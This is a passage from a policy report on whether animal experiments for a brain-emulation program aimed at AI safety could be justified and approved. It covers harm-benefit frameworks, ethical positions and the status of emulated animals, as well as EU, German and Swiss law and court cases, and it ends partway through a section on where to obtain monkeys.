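The behavioral biologist Patrick Bateson proposed the best-known method in 1986. It uses a cube with three axes: how much the animals will suffer, how good and important the research is, and how likely it is to bring a medical or other public benefit. A committee scores the project on each axis, and the project should not go ahead if its scores place it in the solid part of the cube.

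Under Bateson's rules, a committee should accept serious suffering only if the research is important and the benefit is likely. Some suffering is too great to accept whatever the benefit. But important research that causes little or no suffering can proceed even if nobody can name a use for it, which protects basic science. The suffering score also depends on the number of animals, so a committee may accept more animals if each one suffers less.

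Pain and knowledge have no common unit, so the edge of the solid part marks what most of the public will accept. Bateson and colleagues later wrote that public opinion was becoming stricter, but that it might reverse if a terrible new plague struck and scientists could develop vaccines only on animals very similar to humans. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would say it is the same kind of emergency. However, a plague has visible victims and vaccines have a record of working, whereas emulation has no record.

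### The 2011 review of British monkey research

Bateson later chaired a panel that judged real projects along these lines. The Wellcome Trust's *Review of Research Using Non-Human Primates*, published in 2011, covers 67 grants that began between 1997 and 2006. The panelists worked in fields that use monkeys but did not use monkeys in their own research.

The panel concluded that using monkeys was justifiable in many cases, but that about 9% of the research programs had produced no clear scientific, medical or social benefit. Of 31 neuroscience grants, half had funded work that harmed the animals at the highest of three levels. Most of these had produced good science, but few had led to any visible change in medical treatment. The panel assessed vision research separately and found that four of the 14 grants had produced no publications. It admitted that its scores for medical benefit were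 often informed guesses.

Two of its recommendations apply to an emulation program. Funders should pay for highly invasive, long-term monkey research only if it is very likely to produce a scientific, medical or social benefit. They should also stop overstating the medical benefits of monkey research and give the actual reasons for their decisions. A program that wanted macaques because of AI would be tempted to justify its experiments by citing Parkinson's disease instead, which the second recommendation rules out.

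Critics thought the review was too lenient. *A Critique of the Bateson Review of Research Using Non-Human Primates* (Knight, 2012) argues that it systematically underestimated the harm to the monkeys. The RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity, complained that the funders had no readily available information about what their grants had achieved. The panel had asked for a working group to follow up promising results, but the Medical Research Council postponed it, according to *Medical relevance of UK-funded non-human primate research* (Moore, 2014). An emulation program could do better by writing down in advance what each study is supposed to decide, then publishing whether it did.

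### How committees decide

The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but ordinary committees have to decide in advance, and their decisions are inconsistent. *Harm–benefit analysis* (Grimm, Olsson and Sandøe, 2019) describes an American study in which 50 committees supplied proposals they had recently reviewed, and other committees reviewed them again. The second verdicts were not significantly related to the first. In another study, only a quarter of 28 Canadian committee members said they generally required the benefits to outweigh the harms.

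Grimm and colleagues also find that committees pay little or no attention to how likely the benefit is. The case for an emulation project is weakest on this point, so a committee following normal practice could approve the project without examining its main claim. Scientists also dominate the discussion. In ten American committees, they contributed nearly ten times as much as the community members. Few of these scientists are likely to know much about forecasting AI.

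Some researchers have proposed replacing discussion with scores. A Canadian system from 1992 gives up to five points for each of eight items, including the species, the pain and the number of animals, and a lower total means a less problematic project. Scores are easier to check than discussion, but they hide ethical judgments, and nobody is clearly accountable for those judgments. Grimm and colleagues suggest combining scores with discussion. An emulation program could do this by publishing the committee's scores along with its reasons.

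### Two projects in the cube

The scores below are this report's own, based on applying Bateson's rules to a set of whole-brain mouse maps and to a conventional macaque study in which the monkeys work for several years.

| | Mouse connectome | Macaque recording |
|---|---|---|
| Animals used | 8 to 48 | Usually 2 |
| Suffering of each animal | Low | High |
| Importance of the research | High | High if it tests rules learned in mice, otherwise medium |
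| Likelihood of medical benefit | Low in the near term | Low |
| Likelihood of making AI safer | Very low | Very low |
| Result | Acceptable | Unacceptable as it stands |

Mapping the mouse connectome justifies the harm even without counting any benefit related to AI. Each mouse is anesthetized once and never wakes, and neuroscientists would use the map whether or not anybody built an emulation. Adding protein barcodes would raise the suffering score and make the justification less clear.

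But mapping is the least harmful part of the mouse work. This reference's middle estimate is 48 mice for mapping and 4,000 for perturbation, and most of the perturbation mice would need surgery. If the program sought approval for one experiment at a time, every experiment might pass without anybody weighing the total harm. A committee should therefore ask to see the whole plan before it approves the first map.

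The macaque study fails mainly because of the suffering. The Wellcome Trust panel generally gave recordings from awake monkeys its highest harm score, because they involve many procedures over a long time. But the Animal Procedures Committee's *Review of the assessment of cumulative severity and lifetime experience* (2013), based mostly on 149 macaques and 82 marmosets in British laboratories, found little evidence that the harm from one procedure added to the harm from the next. Most macaques reacted less to restraint and handling over time.

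The same review found low-grade infections in 24 of 61 macaques with long-term implants. Laboratories had also killed 12 animals early because of complications from a procedure. The figures came from the laboratories' own records and staff, who may not have noticed monkeys that suffered without obvious signs. Even if a committee lowered the suffering score to medium, the likelihood of a benefit outside science would still be low.

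The small validation study proposed earlier has a better chance of approval because it would have a definite use and would harm each monkey less, since recordings could last weeks instead of years. It would still involve surgery, and would start with about 16 monkeys instead of two. A committee could reasonably refuse the study until the method had worked in mice, and then approve it.

### A very large and very unlikely benefit

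Bateson's cube has no separate axis for the size of the benefit. This rarely causes problems in medical research, but the argument for emulation depends on how large the benefit would be. Supporters think emulation might help prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, so even a small chance of success could outweigh the harm to thousands of animals.

The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition supplies numbers for this argument, although it is skeptical of emulation. If its 1% scenario came true, with useful emulations and a global moratorium, having emulations before the moratorium collapsed might cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. According to the memo, spending $1 billion on emulation now would save about half a month, which would raise the chance of having them in time by roughly half a percentage point. The reduction in risk is therefore:

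0.01 × 0.10 × 0.005 = 0.000005, or five in a million

With eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving 40,000 lives on average. This report's middle estimate is that the program would use about 6,500 mice and 88 monkeys. So even on a skeptic's numbers, the experiments have a higher expected value than doing nothing.

The memo nevertheless argues that $1 billion for emulation would be a poor investment, because other ways of reducing the risk would probably achieve more with the same money. A harm-benefit analysis usually compares a project only with doing nothing, so a committee could approve an emulation program that a careful funder should reject.

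The memo's numbers also apply to a different situation from a crash program. They are based on the assumption that advanced AI will eventually do most of the work and finish an emulation in about a year. If a pause were already in force, government agreement to one would no longer be uncertain. But without advanced AI to help, even optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation in the late 2040s. A pause with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 28% chance of lasting 25 years, and with a 10% yearly chance of collapse, it would have about a 7% chance of lasting that long.

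### Whether this would justify anything

The obvious objection is that the same reasoning could justify almost any experiment. Suppose a laboratory claims that its work has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction. That would save 8,000 lives on average, so the laboratory could defend using thousands of monkeys, great apes, or even people who had not consented. Nobody could show that the true chance was one in a billion instead. Counting future generations would make the benefit larger.

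Anyone who counts speculative benefits also has to count speculative harms, such as the risk that emulation research speeds up dangerous AI. According to the memo, that effect is probably tiny, but the chance that the same money prevents a catastrophe is tiny too. Both are so uncertain that it is hard to know which is larger.

A review committee can limit this problem by requiring evidence at each stage. Before the program maps whole mouse brains, the committee could require it to show that a fly or fish model predicts activity the model's builders had not seen. Before each large set of perturbation experiments, the program might have to show that its best models predict different results. Before it uses monkeys, it might have to show that its method works on new mice. The committee would then judge each stage mostly by what the program was likely to learn from it.

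The committee should set the passing scores in advance. A team that has already spent $1 billion will be tempted to call a near miss a success, especially if it thinks the pause is about to end.

Approving the program in stages works well for the scientific claims, but no result in a mouse can show that governments will maintain a pause or that a copied person would make good decisions. AI policy experts would have to review those claims separately before each stage. If the pause ended, there would be much less reason to hurry, and the committee should reconsider any approval that depended on the pause.

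### The main ethical positions

Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on everyone's welfare, including that of animals. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that similar suffering matters equally whatever the species, and has long opposed most animal experiments because they do too little good. *Lives in the Balance* notes that other utilitarians have defended animal research.

In a 2006 BBC documentary, Singer discussed animal experiments with Tipu Aziz, an Oxford neurosurgeon whose research on monkeys had helped lead to a surgical treatment for Parkinson's disease. Aziz said that the treatment had helped 40,000 people and that laboratories worldwide had used only about 100 monkeys. Singer replied that this research was justifiable if there had been no other way to make the discovery. He had never claimed that every animal experiment was wrong, though newspapers reported his reply as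 a change of mind. Singer also said that researchers should ask whether they would do the same experiment on a human with similar mental abilities, such as someone with severe, permanent brain damage.

An emulation program might have a stronger case than Aziz had if its benefit were certain, because by the middle estimate it would use about as many monkeys, and it might help everyone alive. But Aziz could point to patients who had already improved. A utilitarian would have to discount the program's benefit for its low probability and then compare the program with other ways of making AI safer, many of which need no animals.

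The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan rejected this kind of calculation. He argued that any animal with beliefs, desires and a life that can go well or badly for it has value of its own, and that nobody may treat it merely as a means to someone else's benefit. Normal adult mice and monkeys meet this description. On this view, the program would be unacceptable even with more evidence or fewer animals.

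A supporter of emulation might appeal to Regan's own lifeboat example, though Regan denied that it justified animal research. In the example, a boat carrying four people and a dog will sink unless one of them goes overboard. Regan thought the people could throw the dog over, because death would be a smaller loss to the dog. But the dog is already in danger, whereas researchers put laboratory animals in danger to protect somebody else. Dangerous AI might kill mice too, but a mouse that dies for a connectome this year gains nothing from a safer world decades later.

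Others hold that human interests come first. The philosopher Carl Cohen argued that rights belong only to members of a community who can make moral claims on one another, so animals have none. He still thought people should avoid causing them needless pain. Someone with this view could accept both projects in the table if they were likely enough to help people. The memo's objection would still matter, because money spent on emulation cannot pay for other work that might protect more people.

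Most approval systems take a middle position, in which a large enough human benefit can justify some harm to animals. Grimm and colleagues point out that people who believe in animal rights may see this as the majority overruling them rather than a compromise. A program should not expect a careful harm-benefit analysis to win them over.

### Emulated animals

If the program succeeds, it will create a new kind of animal that might also suffer. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for deciding how to treat virtual animals. Gizmodo quotes him as saying it may be best to assume an emulation "could have the same mental processes" as the original. An emulated mouse should therefore get the same consideration as a real mouse until researchers know more.

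In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg argues that if pinching a real mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse involves the same cruel impulse. His argument is partly about the person doing the pinching, so it holds even if the emulation feels nothing.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue more generally in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that one being deserves more moral consideration than another only if there is a relevant difference between them. A good emulation of a mouse would behave like one for the same internal reasons, so the most obvious remaining difference is what it is made of.

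Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, summarizes an objection from Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, such as the way neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. If so, an emulated mouse could squeak and run away without feeling pain. Nobody can currently settle this. Sandberg's principle is a sensible rule in the meantime, because protecting an emulation that feels nothing takes only some time and computing power, whereas hurting one that can feel might cause suffering on a very large scale, since a team can copy it and run it again as often as it likes.

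The greatest danger may come before the emulation works properly. To tune a mouse model, researchers might run thousands of faulty versions, some of which could be in constant panic or pain that no living mouse would survive. Chomanski notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to ban research on artificial consciousness because of risks like this, while others prefer safeguards.

Sandberg's principle greatly weakens an argument that supporters sometimes make for emulation, which is that it would eventually replace laboratory animals. A laboratory that runs a painful experiment 1,000 times on an emulated mouse instead of using 1,000 real mice spares the real mice but may cause just as much suffering.

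Emulation could still reduce suffering, because researchers could stop a run instantly or block the simulated pain signals without side effects. That would help in studies of vision or movement, but much less in research on pain, fear or depression, where the animal's distress is often what the researchers want to study. A more accurate emulation would be more useful for such research but also more likely to suffer.

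Simpler models avoid most of this problem. A digital twin is only a simulation, so the principle gives little reason to protect it. Such a model might replace animals in many experiments sooner, and with fewer ethical doubts, than a whole emulated mouse.

*Can software suffer?* (2014) reports that Sandberg's paper also discusses when it would be acceptable to "kill" or "revive" an emulation, and what it means to end one copy while others keep running. For emulated mice, the answer may depend on whether death is harmful because it takes away a future. If so, pausing a saved emulation does little harm as long as somebody restarts it, but deleting the last copy could be as bad as killing a mouse.

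Existing protections were not designed for emulated animals. Chomanski doubts that extending animal welfare law or review boards to them would protect them reliably, and suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf. A program could start more simply by sending experiments on emulated mice to the same committee that reviews experiments on real ones, and by keeping a record of every run, including the failures.

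## Getting approval in Europe

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) governs animal research in the European Union. Each member state has written it into national law, and its own authorities decide on applications, so a program with laboratories in five member states would have to apply in all five. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes*, a guide from Norway's center for the three Rs, points to one important recent amendment, from 2024, which changed the rules on housing and killing animals but not the ones discussed here.

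Article 2 of the Directive limits how far member states' rules can differ. A member state may keep stricter rules only if they were already in force on November 9, 2010, and it may not use them to block animals that another member state has bred lawfully. So a government that wanted to end monkey research today could not simply pass a new ban. It could still refuse individual projects or stop paying for them, and the German city-state of Bremen has tried both. Member states also may not go below the Directive's standards, so a government that wanted to host the program could not attract it by relaxing them.

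### Which purpose fits an emulation

Article 5 is a closed list of purposes:

- basic research
- applied research into disease, into physiological conditions, or into animal welfare and farming
- developing and testing drugs, food and other products for one of those applied aims
- protecting the environment in the interests of health or welfare
- preserving a species
- higher education and training
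- forensic inquiries

Building software is not on the list, and neither is making AI safer.

That leaves basic research as the only serious candidate. The Directive does not define the term, but the European Commission's instructions for compiling animal statistics describe it as work that seeks a fuller understanding of a subject rather than a specific practical application. Most of the early mouse work would easily fit that description. A study of how a neuron's wiring determines its activity adds to knowledge of the brain even if nobody ever builds an emulation.

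The fit gets worse as the program advances. Suppose a mouse emulation already runs well, and the team wants to operate on another 500 mice to make its predictions slightly more accurate. An authority could reasonably ask what anyone would learn about brains from those mice.

| Work | Question about the brain | Fit with basic research |
|---|---|---|
| First mouse connectomes | How much does wiring differ between mice? | Good |
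| Aligned datasets | Does wiring predict activity? | Good |
| Perturbation to decide between two models | Which account of the circuit is right? | Good |
| More recordings to tune a model that already works | None, or a very narrow one | Poor |
| Rehearsals for a human emulation | None, if the aim is to test equipment | Poor |

An applicant can name more than one purpose. Andreas Kreiter, a neuroscientist who works with macaques in Bremen, named both basic research and research into physiological conditions in humans and animals. Bremen's administrative court had no doubt that he was pursuing both (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2026). An emulation program could also name both purposes for its mouse experiments, since recording brain activity is a way of measuring physiology. Naming the second purpose would not help with monkeys, because the Directive does not allow their use for it.

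Product development may be another way to get approval, but only if the product serves one of the applied aims. An emulation meant to do AI safety research would not qualify, though one for testing epilepsy drugs might.

### If the applicant names AI safety

An authority would have to refuse an application that gave AI safety as the purpose of its procedures, no matter how important it thought that goal was. It would also have to refuse one that gave a purely engineering goal, such as building a working copy of a mouse brain.

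Leaving out AI safety would also be a mistake. Under Article 37, an application normally includes a public summary of the project's objectives, its predicted harms and benefits, and the number of animals. Member states have to submit these summaries for publication within six months of approval. The program's funders would presumably have announced why they were funding it, so an opponent could compare the announcement with the summary and notice the omission. The authority might then conclude that it had approved the project without knowing its real objective.

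An application would do better to state the purpose of the procedures as learning how a brain's structure determines its activity, and to mention AI safety later as a possible benefit, as a physiologist might mention a future treatment. Article 38 requires the authority to consider whether the results "may ultimately benefit human beings, animals or the environment", wording that does not limit the benefit to medicine. This reading is plausible but untested in court.

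Even if an authority accepted the argument, it might give AI safety little weight. According to the Bremen administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen), basic research does not need to promise a medical use in the near future, but German law rules out animal experiments done purely for knowledge. An authority has to ask what benefit is conceivable, how important it would be, how relevant the project is to it, and how long it would take. An emulation program does well on the first two questions but badly on the last two, because one mouse study would contribute very little to AI safety and any benefit is probably decades away.

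Article 38 also lists expertise that authorities should consider when they judge a project, covering the relevant science, experimental design, veterinary practice and animal care. Little of this would help them judge a forecast about AI, so it would be much safer to submit an application that could succeed on its neuroscience alone.

### Extra conditions for monkeys

Article 8 allows procedures on monkeys only for basic research, preserving a species, or medical work on human conditions that are debilitating or potentially life-threatening. The applicant must also show scientifically that no other kind of animal would do.

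Approval for an emulation project would therefore depend even more heavily on the work counting as basic research. If an authority decided that the work was engineering, it might still approve some of the mouse studies as research into physiological conditions, but it would have no other grounds for approving the monkey studies. The Directive does not allow basic research on the most endangered primates, but rhesus macaques and common marmosets are not in that group.

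Experiments on great apes are effectively banned. A member state can allow them only under the safeguard clause in Article 55, if it considers them essential to preserve a species or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating disease in people. A dangerous AI system would not meet this condition, even if it might kill as many people as an outbreak. A government that uses the clause has to inform the Commission immediately. The Commission, working with a committee of member states, then either authorizes the measure for a limited time or orders the government to revoke it.

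The safeguard clause's two other uses are to extend monkey research to human medical conditions that are not debilitating and to allow a procedure that would otherwise be too severe. Neither use gets around Article 5. If governments wanted to permit animal experiments for AI safety as such, they would have to amend the Directive, which would normally require a proposal from the Commission and the agreement of the Parliament and the Council.

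Article 10 restricts where the animals come from. Laboratory mice must be bred for research. Monkeys must be the offspring of captive-bred animals or come from a colony that sustains itself without taking animals from the wild. Member states can grant exceptions for scientific reasons, but needing more monkeys sooner does not qualify.

### Whether no other species will do

Kreiter's application shows what an authority might accept. He argued that only monkeys, particularly Old World monkeys such as macaques, have brains similar enough to human brains for his questions. He also needed to build on earlier findings that exist only for macaques, and his tasks were too demanding for most other animals. The court accepted this, and an expert agreed that macaque brains are in many respects more like human brains than other mammals' brains are. The court treated the findings' usefulness to people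 as a separate matter, to be weighed later.

The small validation study proposed earlier would be the easiest to get approved, because it would test whether rules learned in mice also hold in primates, which experiments on more mice cannot show. The applicant would still have to explain why human patients and slices of surgical tissue were not enough, because the Directive requires a method without live animals wherever a suitable one exists. A crash program would weaken its case if it applied before it had any rules from mice to test.

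Each of the ten additional recording and perturbation studies in the middle estimate would need separate approval, and some would probably be refused. A study of how the fovea guides eye movements should be approved, and so should one on parts of the prefrontal cortex that mice barely have. A general survey of sleep or of how neurons respond to dopamine probably would not be, unless mouse results had already failed to carry over.

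The case for approving a full monkey emulation is the weakest, because researchers can answer most of the same questions first with other brains. The program could reasonably apply for approval only after a mouse emulation had succeeded and the validation study had failed.

Under Article 13, researchers must prefer the animals least capable of suffering that would still give satisfactory results. An authority might therefore ask why a study needs macaques when marmosets would be adequate, although nobody has a good way of showing which suffers less.

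### Severity and project evaluation

Under Article 15, the authority assigns each procedure to a severity class. The class depends on the worst effect that researchers expect any one animal to experience after every suitable refinement. Most recording studies start as moderate because they involve opening the skull. Long-lasting moderate suffering counts as severe, so years of restraint and repeated surgery could move a macaque project into the severe class.

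Article 15 also prohibits procedures that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. The Verwaltungsgericht Bremen distinguished this from long-lasting moderate suffering, which puts a procedure in the severe class but does not trigger the prohibition, because the suffering itself is not severe. The prohibition would therefore stop few of the experiments that an emulation program needs.

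A severe classification would still make approval harder. German law requires a project to have outstanding importance if it causes considerable suffering that lasts or keeps recurring. The court set the threshold for this rule at severe suffering, rejecting the view of Bremen's health ministry that anything more than trivial suffering was enough. If the ministry's view had prevailed, most macaque recording projects in Germany would probably have needed to show outstanding importance.

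In the project evaluation required by Article 38, the authority checks the scientific case, the three Rs, the severity class and the justification for using monkeys, then weighs the harm against the benefit. It also decides whether the project needs a retrospective assessment, which Article 39 makes compulsory for every project that uses monkeys or includes severe procedures. In that assessment, the authority examines whether the project achieved its objectives, how much harm it caused, and what others could learn about reducing that harm.

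For a five-year project, that assessment could come after the program had ordered its next monkeys. A program that releases animals in batches should ask for an earlier date, ideally at the end of the first batch.

### From application to first recording

Article 36 requires approval before a project begins. Article 41 gives the authority 40 working days, or about eight weeks, to decide. The authority can extend this deadline once, by up to 15 working days, if the project is complex or multidisciplinary, and an emulation project would probably be both.

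The 40-day time limit starts only when the application is complete and correct, so the applicant may first spend months answering the authority's requests for more information. *Pilotstudie zur Praxis der Genehmigungsverfahren für Tierversuche in Deutschland*, a survey of how approval works in Germany, found delays, a heavy administrative workload and too little certainty for planning.

Kreiter applied on August 14, 2023, and received his refusal on November 13. That is 63 working days in Bremen, longer than even the extended limit, although the authority may not have considered the application complete when he submitted it.

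The table gives estimated times, in months, for one macaque project. The decision times come from the Directive. The rest are rough guesses that assume a breeder has suitable monkeys for sale.

| Step | Fast | Ordinary | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions until the application is complete | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Decision | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Delivery, quarantine and settling in | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Training | 3 | 8 | 12 |
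| Surgery and recovery | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **8** | **18.5** | **27.5** |

The fast case is for a monkey that only has to watch pictures, and the slow case is for one that has to learn a difficult task. Writing the application would take another few months. In the ordinary case, approval takes about a quarter of the time, so even immediate approval would not bring the first recording much closer. Shorter training would help more, which is another reason to choose passive viewing for the validation study.

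The program could save some time by buying monkeys while the authority was still considering the application. The monkeys could go through quarantine and get used to their keepers, as long as nobody did anything to them that counted as a procedure. But if the authority refused the application, the program would own monkeys it could not use.

Article 40 limits an approval to five years. In the ordinary case, the first recording comes 14 months after approval, leaving just under four years for data collection. Any later change that might make things worse for the animals, such as a larger implant, needs an amendment and a new evaluation. Crash programs change their methods often, so the application should describe the likely alternatives. The authority can then approve two or three kinds of probe together.

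None of these totals allows for a refusal or a lawsuit.

### Ordinary applications in Germany

Ärzte gegen Tierversuche's *ÄgT-Journal 2/2026* (2026) reports that German authorities approve more than 99% of applications. The group presents the figure as a criticism. Applicants may revise or withdraw weak proposals before a formal decision, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that the authorities are careless. The rate suggests that a conventional mouse project is very likely to be approved.

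German authorities must approve a project that meets the legal conditions, and a researcher can challenge a refusal in court. In eight of Germany's 16 states, recognized animal protection groups can also challenge an approval in court.

One such case ended in Berlin on November 25, 2026. Die Vegionale's *Gericht lässt Versuch an 472 Mäusen zu* (2026) describes a project at the Charité hospital in which researchers were to inject tumor cells into the brains of 472 mice and kill the mice after 22 days. The court allowed the experiment, accepting that the suffering was moderate and that the authority had plausibly shown there was no alternative. It gave great weight to the purpose, because patients with this type of tumor survive only about 15 months after diagnosis. An emulation project could not cite the needs of patients in the same way.

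The lawsuit lasted more than three years, but the research could continue throughout because this kind of suit does not suspend an approval. Die Vegionale, an animal-protection magazine, points out that the mice were probably dead long before the ruling. A program could therefore probably continue approved mouse projects while opponents sued.

Authorities can refuse an animal experiment even if it is connected with a disease. In August 2026, a court in Cologne upheld the refusal of a malaria project for which a professor in Bonn wanted to sew mice together, according to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Professorin will Mäuse aneinander nähen*.

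German law may also change during a program. Julia Stubenbord, the animal welfare commissioner of the state of Baden-Württemberg, wrote to three federal ministers in March about a separate law for scientific animal experiments (Stubenbord 2026, *Gesetz für wissenschaftliche Tierversuche*).

### The Bremen case

Kreiter has worked at the University of Bremen since 1997. His experiments follow the standard pattern for macaque recording, and the city-state approved them from 1998 onward. In 2007, after an intense public debate, its parliament resolved to seek an end to invasive macaque experiments once the current permit ran out. Raspé's *Zur Tierversuchsgenehmigung und deren gerichtlichen Überprüfbarkeit* (2016) recounts that the governing parties put the same goal in their coalition agreement. Gawrylewski's *German monkey studies nixed* reports that Kreiter was working with 24 macaques at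 the time. In October 2008, the authority refused to renew his permit.

Kreiter went to court and obtained interim orders that let him continue. In May 2010, Bremen's administrative court overturned the refusal and told the authority to decide again. In December 2012, Bremen's higher administrative court went further and found the experiments lawful. It based its ruling mainly on the evidence about harm and benefit. It concluded that the monkeys' suffering was moderate at most, and it rated the research's importance as at least high, relying on an expert who described Kreiter's work as highly regarded internationally. DRZE's *Basic research on primates in Bremen* reports that the Federal Administrative Court dismissed a final challenge in January 2014. The dispute had lasted more than five years.

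The dispute began again when a later permit was about to expire. In August 2023, Kreiter applied to continue for five years with his existing monkeys, of which 16 remain, and to add ten more. The university's animal welfare officer and the official advisory commission supported the application, and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found no alternative method. The health ministry still refused, describing the suffering as severe and the likely benefit as low.

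By then, a 2021 change in German law had let courts fully review a project's importance. The ministry's evidence on harm and benefit should therefore have been decisive, but the Bremen Administrative Court found nearly all of it unusable.

One of the ministry's experts on suffering worked for an association that wants to abolish all animal experiments, so the court disregarded her report. The state's animal welfare commissioner had devised her own scoring system, which added points for repeated operations and long periods of water restriction. The court thought this might be a useful contribution to science, but saw no evidence that scientists in the field generally accepted it. Another expert examined the heads of five dead macaques. She could not tell whether the animals had been in pain without knowing how they had behaved and what medication they had received.

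The report on the research's importance had worse problems. Before accepting the job, its author told the ministry that he had ethical concerns about research on living monkeys. The ministry replied that his assessment met with "open ears". The ministry apparently highlighted passages in the draft he sent in, and the final version left out the ethical comments. The ministry also failed to show him two earlier reports that had reached more favorable conclusions.

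The court had no reliable evidence on either harm or benefit and could not weigh them, so it asked which mistake would be worse while the main case continued. Stopping the work would damage the data, and Kreiter would lose grants and staff. Letting it continue would harm the monkeys, but most of them had already had their main operations. On March 2, 2026, the court allowed the work to continue until at most five months after its judgment in the main case. Kreiter may buy and train the ten new monkeys, but he may not operate on them.

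That last restriction matters most for an emulation program. Kreiter could keep working because he already had an experiment under way. A new applicant with no trained monkeys and no data would find it much harder to show that waiting caused irreparable damage, so it would probably have to wait for a final judgment, which could take five years, going by the first Bremen dispute. A program that wanted macaque data quickly would do better to work with established laboratories than to open its own. Those laboratories also have publications and grants, which the court treats as evidence of a project's importance.

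Bremen will probably end the research without winning in court. *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* (Schirrmeister 2026) reports that Kreiter will retire in spring 2030 and that, according to the city-state's science minister, Bremen will then have no more research on macaque brains. Unternehmen-Heute's *Nach jahrelanger Kritik* also reports the decision. Kreiter could argue that a refusal violated his constitutional freedom of research, but nobody has a right to be appointed as his successor. An emulation program should ask a host university about its plans for the next professor as well as the current one.

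### The Zurich rulings

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its law also requires authorities to weigh the knowledge an experiment could produce against the animals' suffering. The Federal Supreme Court's ruling *BGE 135 II 405* (2009) concerned two researchers at an institute shared by the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. According to Sprecher, they wanted to record from single neurons while the animals learned.

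According to the University of Zurich's *What do the Courts say?*, the canton's veterinary office approved the experiment in October 2006, although the canton's animal experimentation commission had asked it to refuse. The commission and six of its members appealed, and in February 2007 the canton's health department revoked the permit. The researchers lost in the cantonal court and then, on October 7, 2009, in the Federal Supreme Court, which rejected a second macaque project the same day (Bundesgericht 2009).

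Both rulings depended on the balance between harm and benefit. The expected gain in knowledge was fairly small and the burden on the monkeys was fairly high. The court held that basic research has to pass this test like any other research, and that neither freedom of research nor animal welfare automatically comes first. It also gave weight to how closely monkeys are related to people and to the "dignity of the creature", a principle in the Swiss constitution.

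Bremen's ministry later cited the Swiss decision as evidence that such experiments cause severe suffering. The Bremen Administrative Court was unconvinced, because the Swiss judges had not assessed the suffering themselves. They had only declined to overrule the cantonal authorities, who had chosen the highest severity grade although experts disagreed about it. The advisory commission in Zurich had also opposed the experiment there, while the one in Bremen supported Kreiter's. Very similar experiments can therefore be approved or rejected depending on who assesses them first.

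The 2009 ruling would be especially awkward for an emulation program because it allowed the researchers to count only the knowledge expected from the particular experiment, not the value of the larger project it belonged to. In 2022, Zurich's administrative court applied the same principle to an experiment on zebra finches. Researchers proposing a Swiss macaque study could count the value of testing whether a rule from mice holds in primates, but not the benefits of a finished human emulation, let alone those of preventing an AI catastrophe.

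Under the zebra finch ruling, later uses of basic research do count if the applicant can support them scientifically, and more concrete uses count for more. The applicant also has to prove that there is no gentler method, including any that becomes available while the case is under way. The question in that case was whether wireless equipment could replace cables. A program that planned to hold monkeys' heads still might have to defend that choice again each time somebody released a better wireless implant.

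The 2009 rulings did not ban primate research in Switzerland. Zurich's veterinary office later approved another primate project, and opponents appealed in 2014. The canton's government left the permit in place (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, 2015), and it remained in place after a further appeal to the administrative court. The project's supporters linked the research to mental illness, which probably made the benefit easier to weigh than in the earlier cases. The animal protection group Zürcher Tierschutz replied that better methods existed for studying psychiatric disorders.

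### The Commission's plans to phase out animal testing

The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments*, published on June 1, 2026, grew out of a petition that more than 1.2 million people signed. It covers 15 areas of law, including industrial chemicals, pesticides, food additives and chemical medicines, but it does not restrict basic research.

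Even within safety testing, the plan leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological medicines. Laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals for regulatory testing between 2015 and 2023, almost 40% of them for chemical safety and most of the rest for biological products.

The roadmap contains 22 actions and more than 30 recommendations for particular tests, but no deadline for ending animal testing. EARA's *EU roadmap sets path for a gradual phase out of animal testing* calls it a central condition that new methods protect people and the environment as well as the existing ones do. The Commission will hold a conference by 2029 to review progress.

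The roadmap treats biomedical research mainly as something to fund. Under a separate policy, governments, companies and researchers work together to develop methods that don't use animals, and the EU's research program has set aside €49 million for such methods in 2026 and 2027. Neither measure removes a laboratory's right to apply for animal experiments, but they could make approval harder over time, because authorities can ask about each new method that works as an alternative.

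The Directive already has the final goal of replacing all animals in research, including basic research, as soon as this is scientifically possible, but it sets no deadline either. As of December 2026, an emulation program in the EU was at far greater risk from a refusal of its own application than from the Commission's roadmap.

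## Choosing a country and obtaining monkeys

The program would have to choose a host country and a supplier together, because some countries that allow the experiments have few monkeys to spare, and China, which has the most, stopped exporting them in 2020. As of late 2026, the best place for the small validation study, which would start with about 16 monkeys, is an established laboratory in Germany or the Netherlands. The program could realistically order several hundred macaques only in the United States or China, and each has a serious drawback.

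| Country | Who approves a project | Facilities | Supply | Political direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | National authority, under the Directive | One large center, a few university laboratories | The center's own colony of about 1,000 | Research continues, with a review in 2030 |
| Germany | State authority, under the Directive | German Primate Center, university laboratories | The center's own colony, imports | National support, some local opposition |
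| Britain | National government, under similar rules | University and commercial laboratories | Mostly imports | Gradual replacement |
| United States | The institution's own committee | Seven national centers, many others | Large domestic colonies and imports | Health officials want to end animal experiments |
| China | The institution's own committee | 23 government-backed facilities | At least 200,000 captive macaques, no exports | Expansion |

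### The Netherlands

The Biomedical Primate Research Centre (BPRC) in Rijswijk breeds its own macaques and sometimes provides them to outside researchers. It depends on a government subsidy whose terms parliament changed twice within a year.

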